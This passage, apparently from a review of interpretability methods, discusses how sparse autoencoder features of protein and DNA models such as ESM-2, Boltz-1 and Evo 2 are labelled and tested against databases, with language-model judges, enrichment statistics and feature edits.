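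A correct match can still be a poor description. Feature 7653 matches "tyrosine recombinase domain" but fires on only part of that domain, while an auditor who knew only the label would expect it to fire across the whole domain. Other labels are too narrow. Three related features all match the TonB-dependent receptor barrel, a barrel-shaped structure that bacteria use to import nutrients. One has an F1 of 0.998 and fires almost nowhere else. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, also fire on other kinds of barrel, but the program can only choose from the concepts on its list.

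Features also share labels, as in McCann's study of hand-written labels. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, found four features of the same ESM-2 model that match "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain" in InterPro, a larger database that combines several others. Each fires on a different part of the domain. To tell such features apart automatically, they trained a small classifier for each feature that uses the shape of the nearby protein chain and some information about its amino acids to predict where the feature fires. They compared which measurements the classifiers relied on. This test distinguished 78% of the layer 4 features that shared a label. It is rather lenient, because two classifiers can rely on different measurements to find the same place.

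### Descriptions written by a language model

To describe features that the Swiss-Prot concepts did not cover, Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table of 40 proteins for each feature. They chose proteins that activated the feature to varying degrees, including some that did not activate it, which guards against the narrow labels that come from using only the strongest examples. The table listed the feature's peak value in each protein, the positions where it was active, and the protein's Swiss-Prot record, which included free text about function and family that the F1 matching could not use.

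After writing a description of a feature, Claude received the records of other proteins and predicted how strongly the feature would peak in each. Across 1,200 randomly chosen features, the median correlation between predicted and actual peaks was 0.72.

That score is good, but the test was fairly easy. Claude had to predict which proteins activate a feature, not where in the protein it fires, so a description that named the right protein family but the wrong amino acids could still score well. The proteins that did not activate the feature were random, not close relatives of those that did. Simon and Zou also excluded features for which they could not find 20 strongly activating proteins, and unfamiliar biology may well be more common among these rare features.

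How closely a feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept was only weakly correlated (0.11) with how accurate its description was. The receptor feature with the F1 of 0.998 has a description that scores 0.73, while feature 9047 matches no concept and has a description that scores 0.80. Simon and Zou conclude that a language model can describe features that do not fit the database's categories.

This is a fair conclusion, but the descriptions still depend on the database. Claude described feature 9047 as firing in glycosyltransferases, enzymes that transfer sugars, but the records it read named the proteins and gave their functions. The curators had described the proteins but had not marked the positions where the feature fires.

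Claude's predictions were less accurate for feature 8386, which fires on the hexapeptide beta helix, a coil in which a pattern of amino acids repeats every six positions. Swiss-Prot has no annotation for this shape, and the proteins that contain it do many different jobs, so their records have little in common. Simon and Zou suggest that this variety of functions may explain the lower accuracy. A structural biologist could recognise the coil in a picture of the folded protein, which a labeler that reads only records doesn't have.

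### What an unlabelled feature might be

More than 80% of the features have no Swiss-Prot label. Some may respond to biology that nobody has described, and others to something well known that the database omits. Still others may be artefacts, directions that help the SAE reconstruct activations but correspond to nothing in a protein.

No single test separates these possibilities. If the database has a gap, another source or the protein's folded structure may fill it. If the feature is an artefact, it will probably disappear when someone retrains the SAE, or changing it will not have the effect on the model that its firing pattern suggests. Establishing that the feature reflects new biology takes a laboratory experiment.

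Swiss-Prot is often missing annotations. Feature 939 fires on one amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. Simon and Zou found one protein that strongly activates the feature but has no Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. InterPro lists the motif for that protein, so the activation counted as an error in the F1 score only because the Swiss-Prot record was incomplete.

Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, automated this kind of search. They compared features with more than 20 annotation sources and aligned the folded structures around where each feature fires. They found at least 491 missing annotations in CATH, a database that classifies proteins by structure. Databases can also lack entire concepts. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the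 Eukaryotic Linear Motif database contained only about 350 motifs as of 2025, and attributes such gaps to the slow experimental work each motif requires.

Comparing structures helps even when no database has an entry. Silberg and colleagues found that 615 of 10,240 features fire on consistently similar structures in metagenomic proteins, which come from bulk sequencing of environmental samples and have not been annotated. A feature this consistent across proteins from unstudied microbes is unlikely to be an artefact, even if it has no name.

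Setlur and colleagues report much wider coverage. At layer 4, local shape predicted where a feature fires significantly better than chance for 93% of features, while InterPro's position-by-position annotations did so for 61%. But most of the shape-based predictions were weak. For 82% of the features with a shape-based annotation, the area under the precision-recall curve was below 0.3, where chance gives about 0.01 and a perfect prediction gives 1. An annotation this weak shows that a feature is related to shape, but not what the feature detects. Setlur and colleagues also acknowledge that the analysis may be circular, because another AI system, AlphaFold, predicted nearly all the structures.

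There is less evidence about artefacts. Delisle and Tan compared two SAEs for GPT-2 and showed that features can vanish when training starts from different random values. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, list this as a limitation of their own protein SAEs. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports a check of whether unlabelled features fire together with labelled ones in models of gene activity in single cells. In these models, 41–55% of features had no annotation, and at least 95% of those belonged to a group that also contained annotated features. However, almost any feature would have passed this check, because nearly all the features fell into only 6 to 12 groups.

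Changing a feature and measuring the effect on the model's predictions gives stronger evidence. Simon and Zou did this with features that fire on the amino acid glycine. Three of them fire on every third position in proteins like collagen, where glycine recurs at that interval, and others fire on glycine generally. They took a short sequence with one glycine, hid the amino acid three places after it, and amplified features only at the visible glycine. Amplifying the periodic features made the model more likely to predict glycine at the hidden position as well, while amplifying the general features affected only the visible position. This supports labelling the periodic features "glycine at every third position" rather than just "glycine", though the researchers tried only a few simple sequences. Most biological concepts have no equally simple prediction to check.

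Laboratory data can also test labels. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares labelled features with experiments that measure how changing one amino acid affects a protein. The protein lost more function in the experiment when the change silenced a labelled feature at more positions.

Researchers mostly have only hypotheses so far about features that may reflect unknown biology. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the feature viewer InterProt, used SAE features to predict properties such as heat resistance and where in the cell a protein ends up. Some of the useful features matched known causes. Others had no known function, and Adams and colleagues suggest that they may point to unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody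 thermostability prediction* lists both known stabilising amino acids and uncharacterised candidates. It also reports that interpreting each feature still relies heavily on manual analysis by experts.

Researchers can check such hypotheses without a new experiment by withholding a recent discovery from the model. Lu, Bau and Jin (*RumiFold*, 2026) trained a chat model, RumiFold, to fold proteins and answer questions about them. They kept the human protein TMEM68 and its relatives out of the main training on protein function. TMEM68's function was unknown until 2023, when experiments showed that it makes a kind of fat and stops doing so when the histidine at position 130 changes. When they asked what the protein does, the model gave the right general class of enzyme, and 11% of its attention fell on position 130, more than on any of the other 323 positions.

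This example covers one selected protein, and the evidence comes from attention (how much the model draws on each position), not from an SAE feature. Lu and colleagues note that comparing the protein with related enzymes would also have suggested position 130. Across 369 other enzymes, attention was only about as accurate at locating known active sites as a simple measure of how deeply each amino acid is buried.

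### How much a labelled share reveals

Lu and colleagues also trained SAEs on the information RumiFold stores about each amino acid while folding a protein and uses when answering questions. They compared 16,384 features with more than 9,000 Swiss-Prot concepts, most of which were properties of whole proteins, such as family or function. They labelled a feature only if it predicted a concept on new proteins better than an untrained SAE of the same size. They labelled 13.7% of the features, compared with 1.1% for the untrained SAE, so chance might account for about one label in twelve.

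The comparison shows that training the SAE matters, but it does not test whether training the language model does. Simon and Zou tested that by shuffling the language model's weights. Lu and colleagues point out that their scores are lower bounds, because a missing Swiss-Prot annotation lowers a feature's score even when the feature is right.

A higher labelled share does not mean a better set of features. The same procedure labelled 21.3% of features in the activations that RumiFold receives from a separate protein model, ESM-C, but most of these detect a protein family. Only 7 of 69 kinds of active site (the place where an enzyme's reaction happens) had a dedicated feature there, compared with 19 in RumiFold after its training on protein function. An auditor looking for active sites would therefore prefer RumiFold's features, even though a smaller share of them were labelled.

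Parsan and colleagues instead counted how many Swiss-Prot concepts have at least one matching feature, using Simon and Zou's F1 score. They compared ESM-2 models with 8 million and 3 billion parameters, training two types of SAE on each. In the larger model, both types found 233 of 476 concepts. In the smaller one they found 72 and 95. The gain was uneven, as these results for one type of SAE show:

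| Kind of concept | Number | Found, 3 billion parameters | Found, 8 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 76% | 28% |
| Regions | 55 | 36% | 24% |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 33% | 13% |
| Short motifs | 37 | 14% | 8% |

A concept with no matching feature in a small model may therefore have one in a larger model, though most short motifs still have no match. Even in the larger model, at most 13% of an SAE's features can have a label, because each SAE had 20,480 features and produced at most 2,677 matches between a feature and a concept. The matches cover only 233 concepts, about 11 matches per concept, so many features must share a label.

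A language model can label every feature. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, report that GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features of an SAE that Biohub released for a 6-billion-parameter version of ESM-C. Some of the descriptions fit well. For example, for the feature most informative about hydrolases, which are enzymes that use water to break bonds, the agents described the arrangement of amino acids typical of hydrolase active sites.

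Hu and colleagues also used the features to sort enzymes into 161 classes, with 78.9% accuracy. But the classifier uses only which features fire, not their descriptions, so it would be just as accurate if every description were wrong. A catalogue with a fluent description for every feature also gives an auditor no sign of which ones might be artefacts, whereas in InterPLM an auditor can see which features match nothing in the database.

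### Patterns that no single feature captures

All these labels assume that the SAE has divided the model's activations into meaningful pieces. There is some evidence that in protein models it does not always do so. One way to look at activations without an SAE is to compare every position in a protein with every other. Take the activation at each position, subtract the protein's average, scale the result to length one and call it $\mathbf{u}_i$. The Gram matrix contains the similarity of each pair of positions:

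$$G_{ij} = \mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_j$$

A feature that is simply on at some positions and off at others makes all the "on" positions resemble one another, which appears as a grid when the matrix is drawn as an image. In a version of ESM-C with 300 million parameters, long alpha helices produce diagonal stripes as well. An alpha helix is a spiral that completes a turn about every 3.6 amino acids, and each position resembles the ones seven places away, roughly two turns along. A simple way to get such stripes is for part of the activation to rotate in a plane as the chain advances. If $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are two perpendicular directions of length one, then

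$$\mathbf{u}_i = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi i}{7}\right)\mathbf{a} + \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi i}{7}\right)\mathbf{b} \quad\Rightarrow\quad G_{ij} = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi (i-j)}{7}\right)$$

The similarity depends only on the distance between the two positions, and it peaks whenever that distance is a multiple of seven.

An SAE can only approximate this rotation with several features, each firing at a different point in the cycle. An auditor who examined one of them would see it fire on every seventh amino acid, with no obvious connection between those amino acids. The feature represents part of one of the most familiar shapes in proteins, but on its own it would look like an artefact or unknown biology. To recognise the shape, the auditor would have to find the other features and look at them together.

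The stripes come from a handful of proteins examined by eye, and some could reflect the sequence more than what the model has learned. If a protein repeats a stretch of sequence, even a model that assigned a random direction to every short run of letters would produce a diagonal stripe. The similarity also fades along a helix. This might come from a separate signal for position, which an SAE could isolate, or the plane itself might turn slowly, which would be harder for an SAE to represent.

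An SAE may still retain the information when the pattern is scattered. Simon and Zou replaced the activations of the small ESM-2 model with their SAEs' reconstructions, one layer at a time, and the model kept at least 98% of its predictive performance, where zero is its performance with that layer's activations deleted.

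## An automated judge that looked mostly at amino-acid identity

A language model can write a description for every feature of a protein model, but an auditor still has to decide which features deserve attention and which descriptions to believe. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, built a procedure that handles the two decisions separately. When they checked the procedure, the language model judging the features did no better than a rule that used only the identity of the highlighted amino acids.

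Boltz-1 is an open model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary* (Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts: a 48-layer trunk that builds up information about each amino acid and each pair of amino acids, and a diffusion module that uses that information to place the atoms. The features here come from layer 20 of the trunk, where an SAE with 2,048 features keeps the strongest 256 at each amino acid. Jedryszek and Crook count a feature as firing only where it reaches 60% of its maximum.

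### From a feature to a tested claim

The procedure first ranks features by whether they reappear when researchers retrain the SAE with a different random seed. This is reasonable to try because features often don't reappear. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. In a smaller model, the features that recurred across seeds had better label scores on average, though many of the others were interpretable too.

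Jedryszek and Crook used three SAEs and paired each feature of the first with one feature in each of the others. If $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction and $\mathbf{d}'_i$ and $\mathbf{d}''_i$ are the directions of its partners, its stability is

$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_i)| + |\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}''_i)|\right)$$

A feature with the same direction in all three SAEs scores 1, and the filter keeps features that score at least 0.5.

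The intruder test comes next, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. It uses five stretches of protein, four genuine and one intruder, instead of passages of text. In a separate step, the same model writes a one-sentence description of the feature from examples of it firing. The researchers then turn each description into a prediction. For instance, "fires on zinc-coordination residues" becomes the prediction that the feature fires unusually often where Swiss-Prot records a zinc-binding site. They choose the matching database category by hand before computing any results, and a short program does the counting.

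The experiment covered 141 features that fire fairly rarely. The judge saw about 40 trials per feature, or 5,640 trials, and a feature passed if the judge was right at least half the time. Seventeen passed. By coincidence, 17 features also met the stability threshold, and nine were in both groups. Judging only the stable features would have meant judging 1.9 features for each one that passed, instead of 8.3. This would save little money, since judging all 141 cost $28.76 and training two extra SAEs would probably cost more.

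The first version of the judge could write only 16 tokens per answer. It scored 0.17 on 20 features known to detect a single amino acid, where guessing would score 0.2. With 512 tokens, it scored 0.97. Without these known cases to test the judge on, the researchers could easily have concluded that the features were uninterpretable.

### What the judge responded to

Each stretch in a trial was 33 amino acids long and came with the protein's name, up to five nearby Swiss-Prot annotations and some highlighted amino acids. In the four genuine stretches, the highlighting showed where the feature fired. For the intruder, the researchers copied a highlighting pattern from another of the feature's own stretches, which kept the positions of the highlights from giving the intruder away. A rule that used only those positions scored 0.204, but a similar rule would have scored 0.804 if the intruder's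 highlights had been placed at random.

Such giveaways also occur in tests for ordinary language models. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored tests for 500 GPT-2 features, in which a judge decides whether a label fits the marked tokens in a passage. The language-model judges scored 0.838. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number used in passages where the feature was inactive, scored 0.969. Chen recommends reporting every score beside that of the best rule that doesn't use the label.

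Copying the highlighting pattern hides the intruder's position, but the highlights land on whatever amino acids are there. If a feature fires only on cysteine, the four genuine stretches have highlighted cysteines and the intruder usually has something else. Jedryszek and Crook also tested a rule that picked the odd one out by comparing only the mix of highlighted amino acids. It scored 0.363, slightly better than the judge's 0.343. Of the 17 features that passed with the judge, 16 also passed with this rule.

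That overlap alone doesn't prove that the judge relied on identity, because any method can easily recognise a feature for a single amino acid. Better evidence comes from 150 trials in which the intruder and the genuine stretches had the same most common highlighted amino acid. The judge scored 0.153 on these trials, no better than guessing, compared with 0.346 on the other trials for the same features.

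A failed test therefore reveals little about the 124 rejected features. It mostly means their highlighted amino acids were too varied for the judge to spot the intruder. A feature that fires on many kinds of amino acid buried in the protein's core would probably fail, even if a structural biologist could easily recognize it. Of the 111 features for which no single amino acid made up half the firing, only one passed. The judge also rejected feature 329, with a score of 0.42, although a later check against Swiss-Prot supported its description as a zinc-binding feature. The pass mark was also strict, as the judge scored significantly above chance on 61 of the 141 features but rejected 124.

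The prompt may have caused part of the bias, because it instructed the judge to start from the simplest explanation, "the literal amino-acid identity", before considering anything more complex. Jedryszek and Crook tried four wordings, but only on the 20 features that each detect one amino acid, where a judge that ignores context does well. They did not test whether another prompt would make the judge use context. A different prompt might help, since van der Ben and colleagues found that in language models, the choices made in running such tests, including the prompt's wording, together affected scores more than the type of SAE did.

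Ignorance of biochemistry is a less likely explanation. The same language model named zinc sites and a motif found in protein kinases when asked to describe features, although nearby annotations helped it. *Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) also had some success asking a language model directly whether each feature of ESMFold, another structure predictor, reflected a type of amino acid or a real biological concept. The labeler was not given a measure of how consistently each feature fired on one amino acid, yet the features it assigned to a type of amino acid averaged 0.85 on that measure, and structural ones averaged 0.45. This shows that a labeler can tell the two kinds apart, though not that it would recognise context in an intruder test.

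### Testing context among amino acids of the same type

A description such as "histidine in the HRD motif" contains one claim about the amino acid and another about its context. All 17 claims about amino acids held, as expected, since the describer had seen the highlighted amino acids. The claims about context need a more careful check, because some amino acids are much more common in certain contexts. For example, *Integrated analysis of the redoxome and zinc proteome* reports that about 40% of the amino acids that bind zinc in known protein structures are cysteines and 30% are histidines. A feature that fired on random cysteines would therefore hit zinc sites more often than average and appear to confirm a "zinc-binding" label.

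Geneticists face the same problem. As *Avoiding the pitfalls of gene set enrichment analysis with SetRank* explains, comparing genes active in brain tissue with the whole genome makes brain-specific processes look significant even if the condition under study doesn't affect them. The remedy in both cases is a fairer comparison group. For a feature said to fire on amino acid $X$ in some context, Jedryszek and Crook computed the enrichment among amino acids of type $X$ only:

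$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{P(\text{context} \mid \text{feature fires on an } X)}{P(\text{context} \mid \text{any } X)}$$

The HRD motif shows how much this matters. Protein kinases are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins, and most of them contain the sequence histidine-arginine-aspartate, written HRD, near the place where the reaction happens. Claude described feature 1817 as firing on the motif's histidine. The test proteins contain 196,175 amino acids and 23 HRD motifs, and the published figures imply about 4,940 histidines. They also imply that the feature fires on 17 amino acids, all of them histidines, of which nine are in an HRD motif. Its enrichment is therefore

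$$\frac{9/17}{23/4940} \approx 114$$

with a 95% confidence interval of 68 to 178. Compared with all amino acids, the same nine hits would give $(9/17)/(23/196{,}175) \approx 4{,}516$. The extra factor of about 40 reflects only the fact that the feature fires on histidines, which are about one in 40 of the amino acids. The enrichments of other features shrink too, in two cases almost to 1:

| Description | Enrichment against all amino acids | Enrichment among the named type |
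|---|---|---|
| Histidine in the HRD motif | 4,516 | 114 |
| Zinc binding (four features) | 23 to 79 | 6 to 13 |
| Isolated cysteine | 68.5 | 1.28 |
| Glycine in loops | 1.85 | 1.13 |

Of the 16 context claims that the researchers could test, 11 held, meaning that the confidence interval for the enrichment lay entirely above 1. The seventeenth description named tryptophan but no context. However, three of the 11 enrichments were below 2, and the glycine feature did not fire specifically in loops. Two of the five failures rest on only four and seven amino acids in the claimed context, too few to refute the descriptions.

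The check is not fully independent, because the describer had seen some of the Swiss-Prot annotations later used to test it. Leaving out the proteins it had seen changed no verdict. A stricter test left out every protein that supplied any of a feature's examples, whether or not the describer had seen it. The claims for two features, including the HRD one, then could not be tested, and the claim for a third no longer held.

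Missing annotations in Swiss-Prot are another concern. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Boltz-1's activations to recognise helices, and 90% of the apparent false positives were helices that Swiss-Prot had not marked. Such gaps affect an enrichment less than a count of errors, because the ratio stays the same if annotations are missing at the same rate where the feature fires and elsewhere.

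Even a strong enrichment confirms only where a feature fires. The published description of feature 1817 is "HRD-motif catalytic His", but the motif's aspartate, not its histidine, takes part directly in the reaction. In *Functional Role of Histidine in the Conserved His-x-Asp Motif*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2015) replaced the histidine in one kinase and found that the enzyme lost much or all of its activity. They conclude that the histidine helps hold the active part of the enzyme in shape. The word "catalytic" is therefore misleading, and the describer may have chosen it because it saw an active-site annotation for the nearby aspartate. The feature also fired on eight histidines outside HRD motifs, so the description accounts for only about half of its firing.

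### What the stability filter discarded

Five of the 17 passing features fire at sites where a protein binds something or carries out a reaction. Three are for zinc binding, one is for lysine at binding or active sites, and one is for the HRD histidine. The stability filter kept only the lysine feature, and only narrowly, because its stability fell just below 0.5 without the step that merges near-duplicate features.

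The filter favoured features that track an amino acid regardless of context. Seven of the passing features respond at least weakly to many occurrences of their amino acid, and the filter kept six of them. The other ten respond to their amino acid only in particular contexts, and the filter kept three. Yet the claims about context held for nine of those ten, compared with two of the six that could be tested in the first group. The pattern extends beyond the passing features. In layer 20, 18 amino acids have several dedicated features, and the feature that covered the largest share of its amino acid was stable in all 18 cases, compared with ten expected by chance. Of the 78 remaining dedicated features, 29 were stable.

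Research on language models would have suggested the opposite. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that stable features more often concerned phrases and meaning, while unstable ones tended to respond to fragments of words. Removing the unstable features did little harm to the model's predictions. An auditor who treated stability as a sign of importance based on that result would have missed most of the functional sites in Boltz-1.

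Gerasimov and colleagues also found that different SAEs can divide the same region of activation space differently, so a concept may recur even if no single feature does. Jedryszek and Crook looked for this by comparing groups of features that fire together. On a scale from 0 to 1, the groups for the HRD feature and four zinc features overlapped across seeds by 0.13, compared with 0.36 for amino-acid features. Jedryszek and Crook therefore found no sign of a shared region.

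An SAE that kept fewer features at a time might have found the zinc and HRD features more consistently. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) found that about 64% of features in a small language model were stable when the SAE kept 64 at a time, but only 3% when it kept 256, the number used for Boltz-1. These figures don't transfer directly to Boltz-1 because the models and SAE sizes differ. The Boltz-1 SAEs also had a penalty on large weights, which makes more features recur across seeds in language models (Jedryszek and Crook, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, 2026).

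A simpler filter, which keeps a feature if one amino acid makes up at least half of its firing, did better on this sample. It selected 25 features, including 14 of the 17 that passed and four of the five functional-site features, and it needs only one SAE. But Jedryszek and Crook thought of it after seeing the judge's results on the same features, and a filter based on amino-acid identity will naturally score well with a judge that relies on amino-acid identity. The filter would also discard any feature that responds to a context across many kinds of amino acid.

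### Intruders with the same amino acid

Jedryszek and Crook recommend matched intruders, which are hard negatives for this test. For the HRD feature, all five stretches would have a highlighted histidine, but only the four genuine ones would have it in the motif. A judge that relied on identity would then have to guess, and a feature could pass only if the judge recognised its context. The tryptophan feature, which fires on 98% of tryptophans, would probably fail this test even though its label is correct, so auditors would need the ordinary test as well. Matched intruders would not make the judge better at recognising context, but they would show whether changing the prompt or the judge had helped. So far the only evidence comes from the 150 accidental matches.

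All of these results come from one layer of one model and one judge. The researchers also chose the sample's range of firing frequencies after an earlier comparison found no benefit from stability. They did not run the judge on these 141 features without protein names and annotations, and no human took the test. For features of ordinary text, Paulo and Belrose showed that a language model's intruder scores closely followed human ones, but their human judges could read the text. A similar comparison for Boltz-1 would need biochemists, who might well recognise some of the features that Claude rejected.

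Jedryszek and Crook did not switch off any of the features they validated, so their study also leaves open whether Boltz-1 uses them. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues give a reason not to assume that it does. They found a direction in the trunk's activations that identified amino acids in beta strands, one of the basic shapes in proteins, with an F1 of 0.78, but adding that direction to the activations did not increase the share of strands in the predicted structures.

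## Searching a DNA model for concepts biologists already know

In the studies of protein models, researchers started with a feature and asked what it meant. An auditor can also start with a concept, such as "the start of a gene", and look for the feature that represents it. Researchers did this with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. DNA has an alphabet of only four letters (A, C, G and T, called bases), and nothing as simple as a space or a full stop shows where a gene begins. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* notes that even human experts struggle to read DNA directly.

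Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked with scientists at Arc Institute, the nonprofit research organisation behind the model. The results appeared in February 2025 in a preprint by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. *Nature* published the paper in March 2026, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*.

Evo 2 reads DNA one base at a time and learns to predict the next base. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion bases from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. The main SAE was trained on the smaller 7-billion-parameter version. It converts the 4,096 numbers in each activation at layer 26 of 32 into 32,768 features, of which about 64 are active at each base. Goodfire trained SAEs on several layers and concentrated on layer 26 because its features looked the most biologically interesting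 on a first inspection, so the biology the researchers already recognized influenced the audit before they began searching for concepts.

### From a concept to a feature

Brixi and colleagues call their method contrastive feature search. It needs DNA in which annotations already mark the concept. The researchers run the model and the SAE over this DNA and get 32,768 numbers for every base. They average these numbers over the bases inside the marked regions, do the same for the bases outside, and subtract. If $A$ is the set of bases inside, $B$ the set outside, and $f_i(t)$ the strength of feature $i$ at base $t$, each feature's score is

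$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} f_i(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} f_i(t)$$

The researchers inspect the highest-scoring features as candidates. For some concepts, they also compute an F1 score to measure how well a feature's firing matches the annotations.

A toy example with three features shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose an auditor is searching 1,000 bases of bacterial DNA for coding regions, the parts of genes that specify proteins, and 400 of those bases are coding. Feature 1 fires on all bacterial DNA, feature 2 on coding regions, and feature 3 on the stretches between genes.

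| Feature | Average inside | Average outside | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bacterial DNA) | 5.0 | 5.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 (coding regions) | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 (between genes) | 0.2 | 1.4 | −1.2 |

Feature 1 has the highest average inside the coding regions, so an auditor who skipped the subtraction would choose it. The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of bases have in common, and feature 2 then has the largest difference.

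An F1 score for a common concept means little unless it is compared with the score of a feature that always fires. If feature 2 fires on 380 of the 400 coding bases and on 20 others, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.95. Feature 1 fires everywhere, so it has a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.57. But if 900 of the 1,000 bases were coding, which is close to the usual share in bacteria, feature 1 would also score 0.95, even though it doesn't distinguish coding bases from the others.

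The subtraction also cannot separate the concept from other differences between the two sets. If the coding DNA came from a bacterium and the rest from a human, the search would probably return a feature for bacteria. Choosing a fair comparison takes knowledge of the subject, as it did when Jedryszek and Crook compared histidines only with other histidines.

### What the search found

Brixi and colleagues adapted the search to each concept. Human genes consist of exons, the parts that a cell keeps when it makes a protein, separated by introns, which it cuts out. To find features for these, the researchers ranked features on 50 stretches of human chromosome 1 by the sum

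$$\sum_t f_i(t)\,(4m_t - 3)$$

where $m_t$ is 1 inside the concept and 0 outside. Firing inside counts once in the feature's favour and firing outside counts three times against it, so a feature gets a positive score only if more than three-quarters of its total activation falls inside. The researchers then looked through the features that most often reached the top 20 and chose one for each concept by eye.

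The researchers also searched for features that respond to damaging mutations. Cells read coding DNA three bases at a time, so deleting one base causes a frameshift, which changes how everything after it is read and usually ruins the protein. The researchers introduced mutations into human genes and subtracted each feature's activation on the original from its activation on the mutated version. They kept features that ranked in the top 20 both for frameshifts and for mutations that end a protein too early, then dropped any that also ranked highly for milder mutations. Three features remained, and the researchers studied one of them. Setting up this comparison required knowing which mutations are severe and which are usually mild.

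| Concept | Feature | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding regions | 15680 | Weighted sum, then by eye |
| Introns | 28339 | Weighted sum, then by eye |
| First bases of an exon | 1050 | Weighted sum, then by eye |
| Last base of an exon | 25666 | Weighted sum, then by eye |
| Alpha helices in the encoded protein | 28741 | Correlation with predicted structures |
| Beta sheets in the encoded protein | 22326 | Correlation with predicted structures |
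| Frameshifts and early stops | 24278 (in a second SAE) | Mutated minus original |
| Viral DNA in bacterial genomes | 19746 | Inside minus outside |

Other features correspond to genes that produce certain functional RNAs and to the DNA between genes. The two structure features are the most surprising, since Evo 2 was trained only on DNA and these features correspond to shapes in the proteins that DNA encodes.

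For one group of features, the researchers started from the features themselves. They collected the DNA around the places where each feature fired in 1,000 human promoters (the regions just before genes) and kept the features with a sharp recurring pattern. They then compared these patterns with a database of binding sites for transcription factors, which are proteins that turn genes up or down. This works for short patterns because a program can compare them letter by letter, whereas an exon has no fixed sequence to look up.

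Some of the scoring was generous. The search for exon starts used the first 50 bases of each exon, but the researchers counted only the first 25 for the F1 score, because the feature tended to fire there. They also counted the frameshift feature as correct if it fired anywhere within 100 bases after a mutation. Adjusting a definition to fit a feature is a sensible way to describe the feature, but the resulting F1 no longer measures how well the feature matches the original label.

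The exon and intron features also worked on one gene of the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in Evo 2's training data. This is a fairly weak test, because the training data included the African elephant's genome and the researchers derived the mammoth's exon positions from the elephant's.

The preprint credits ten people with finding the features, seven from Arc Institute and three from Goodfire, but does not record who proposed which concept. The collaboration shows that biologists and interpretability researchers can find such features together. It does not show how many the interpretability researchers would have found alone with a textbook and the public annotations.

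### Checking the prophage feature

Brixi and colleagues most closely examined feature 19746, which fires on prophages. A prophage is DNA that a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, has inserted into a bacterium's genome. To find the feature, they used 100 randomly chosen genomes in which geNomad, a program that detects viral DNA, had marked prophages. They compared each prophage with the bacterial DNA on either side of it, to avoid mistaking a difference between species for a difference between viral and bacterial DNA. The feature also fired on prophages in the *E. coli* genome that were marked in a separate set of annotations.

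The researchers then noticed it firing in a place that neither set of annotations marks as a prophage. Many bacteria keep a record of past infections called a CRISPR array, in which short pieces of foreign DNA, known as spacers, alternate with copies of one repeated sequence. The feature fired on the spacers of an array in *E. coli*. It might have recognised the viral sequences themselves, perhaps because Evo 2 had memorised them, or it might have responded to their position between the repeats. The researchers edited the array to find out:

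| Change to the array | Effect on the feature's firing |
|---|---|
| Scramble every spacer | Pattern unchanged |
| Replace all repeats with the same scrambled sequence | Firing lost on the first two spacers |
| Replace each repeat with a different scrambled sequence | Pattern lost |

Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages and has not simply memorised phage DNA. The first test does rule out memorised sequences as the cause of this firing. But the feature also fires on random letters between the repeats, which suggests that here it detects changing DNA between identical repeats rather than viral DNA. The repeats need not be real ones either. When the researchers replaced them all with a single scrambled sequence, the feature was silent only on the first two spacers, presumably until the model had processed enough copies to detect the pattern. The edits cover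 one array, but only someone who knows what a CRISPR array is would think to run this kind of check.

The researchers also looked at the three places where the feature fired most strongly outside geNomad's annotations, and found genes typical of prophages, including integrases, which insert DNA into a genome. These regions could be prophages that geNomad missed, or other mobile DNA, some of which also carries integrases. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) show how often this ambiguity arises in *LAMBDA*. They ran many DNA models over 80 bacterial genomes and manually reviewed 305 regions that at least two models had flagged but the reference annotations had not. They judged 22 to be likely phages and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 had only a weak phage signal, belonged to other mobile elements or were unlikely to be phages.

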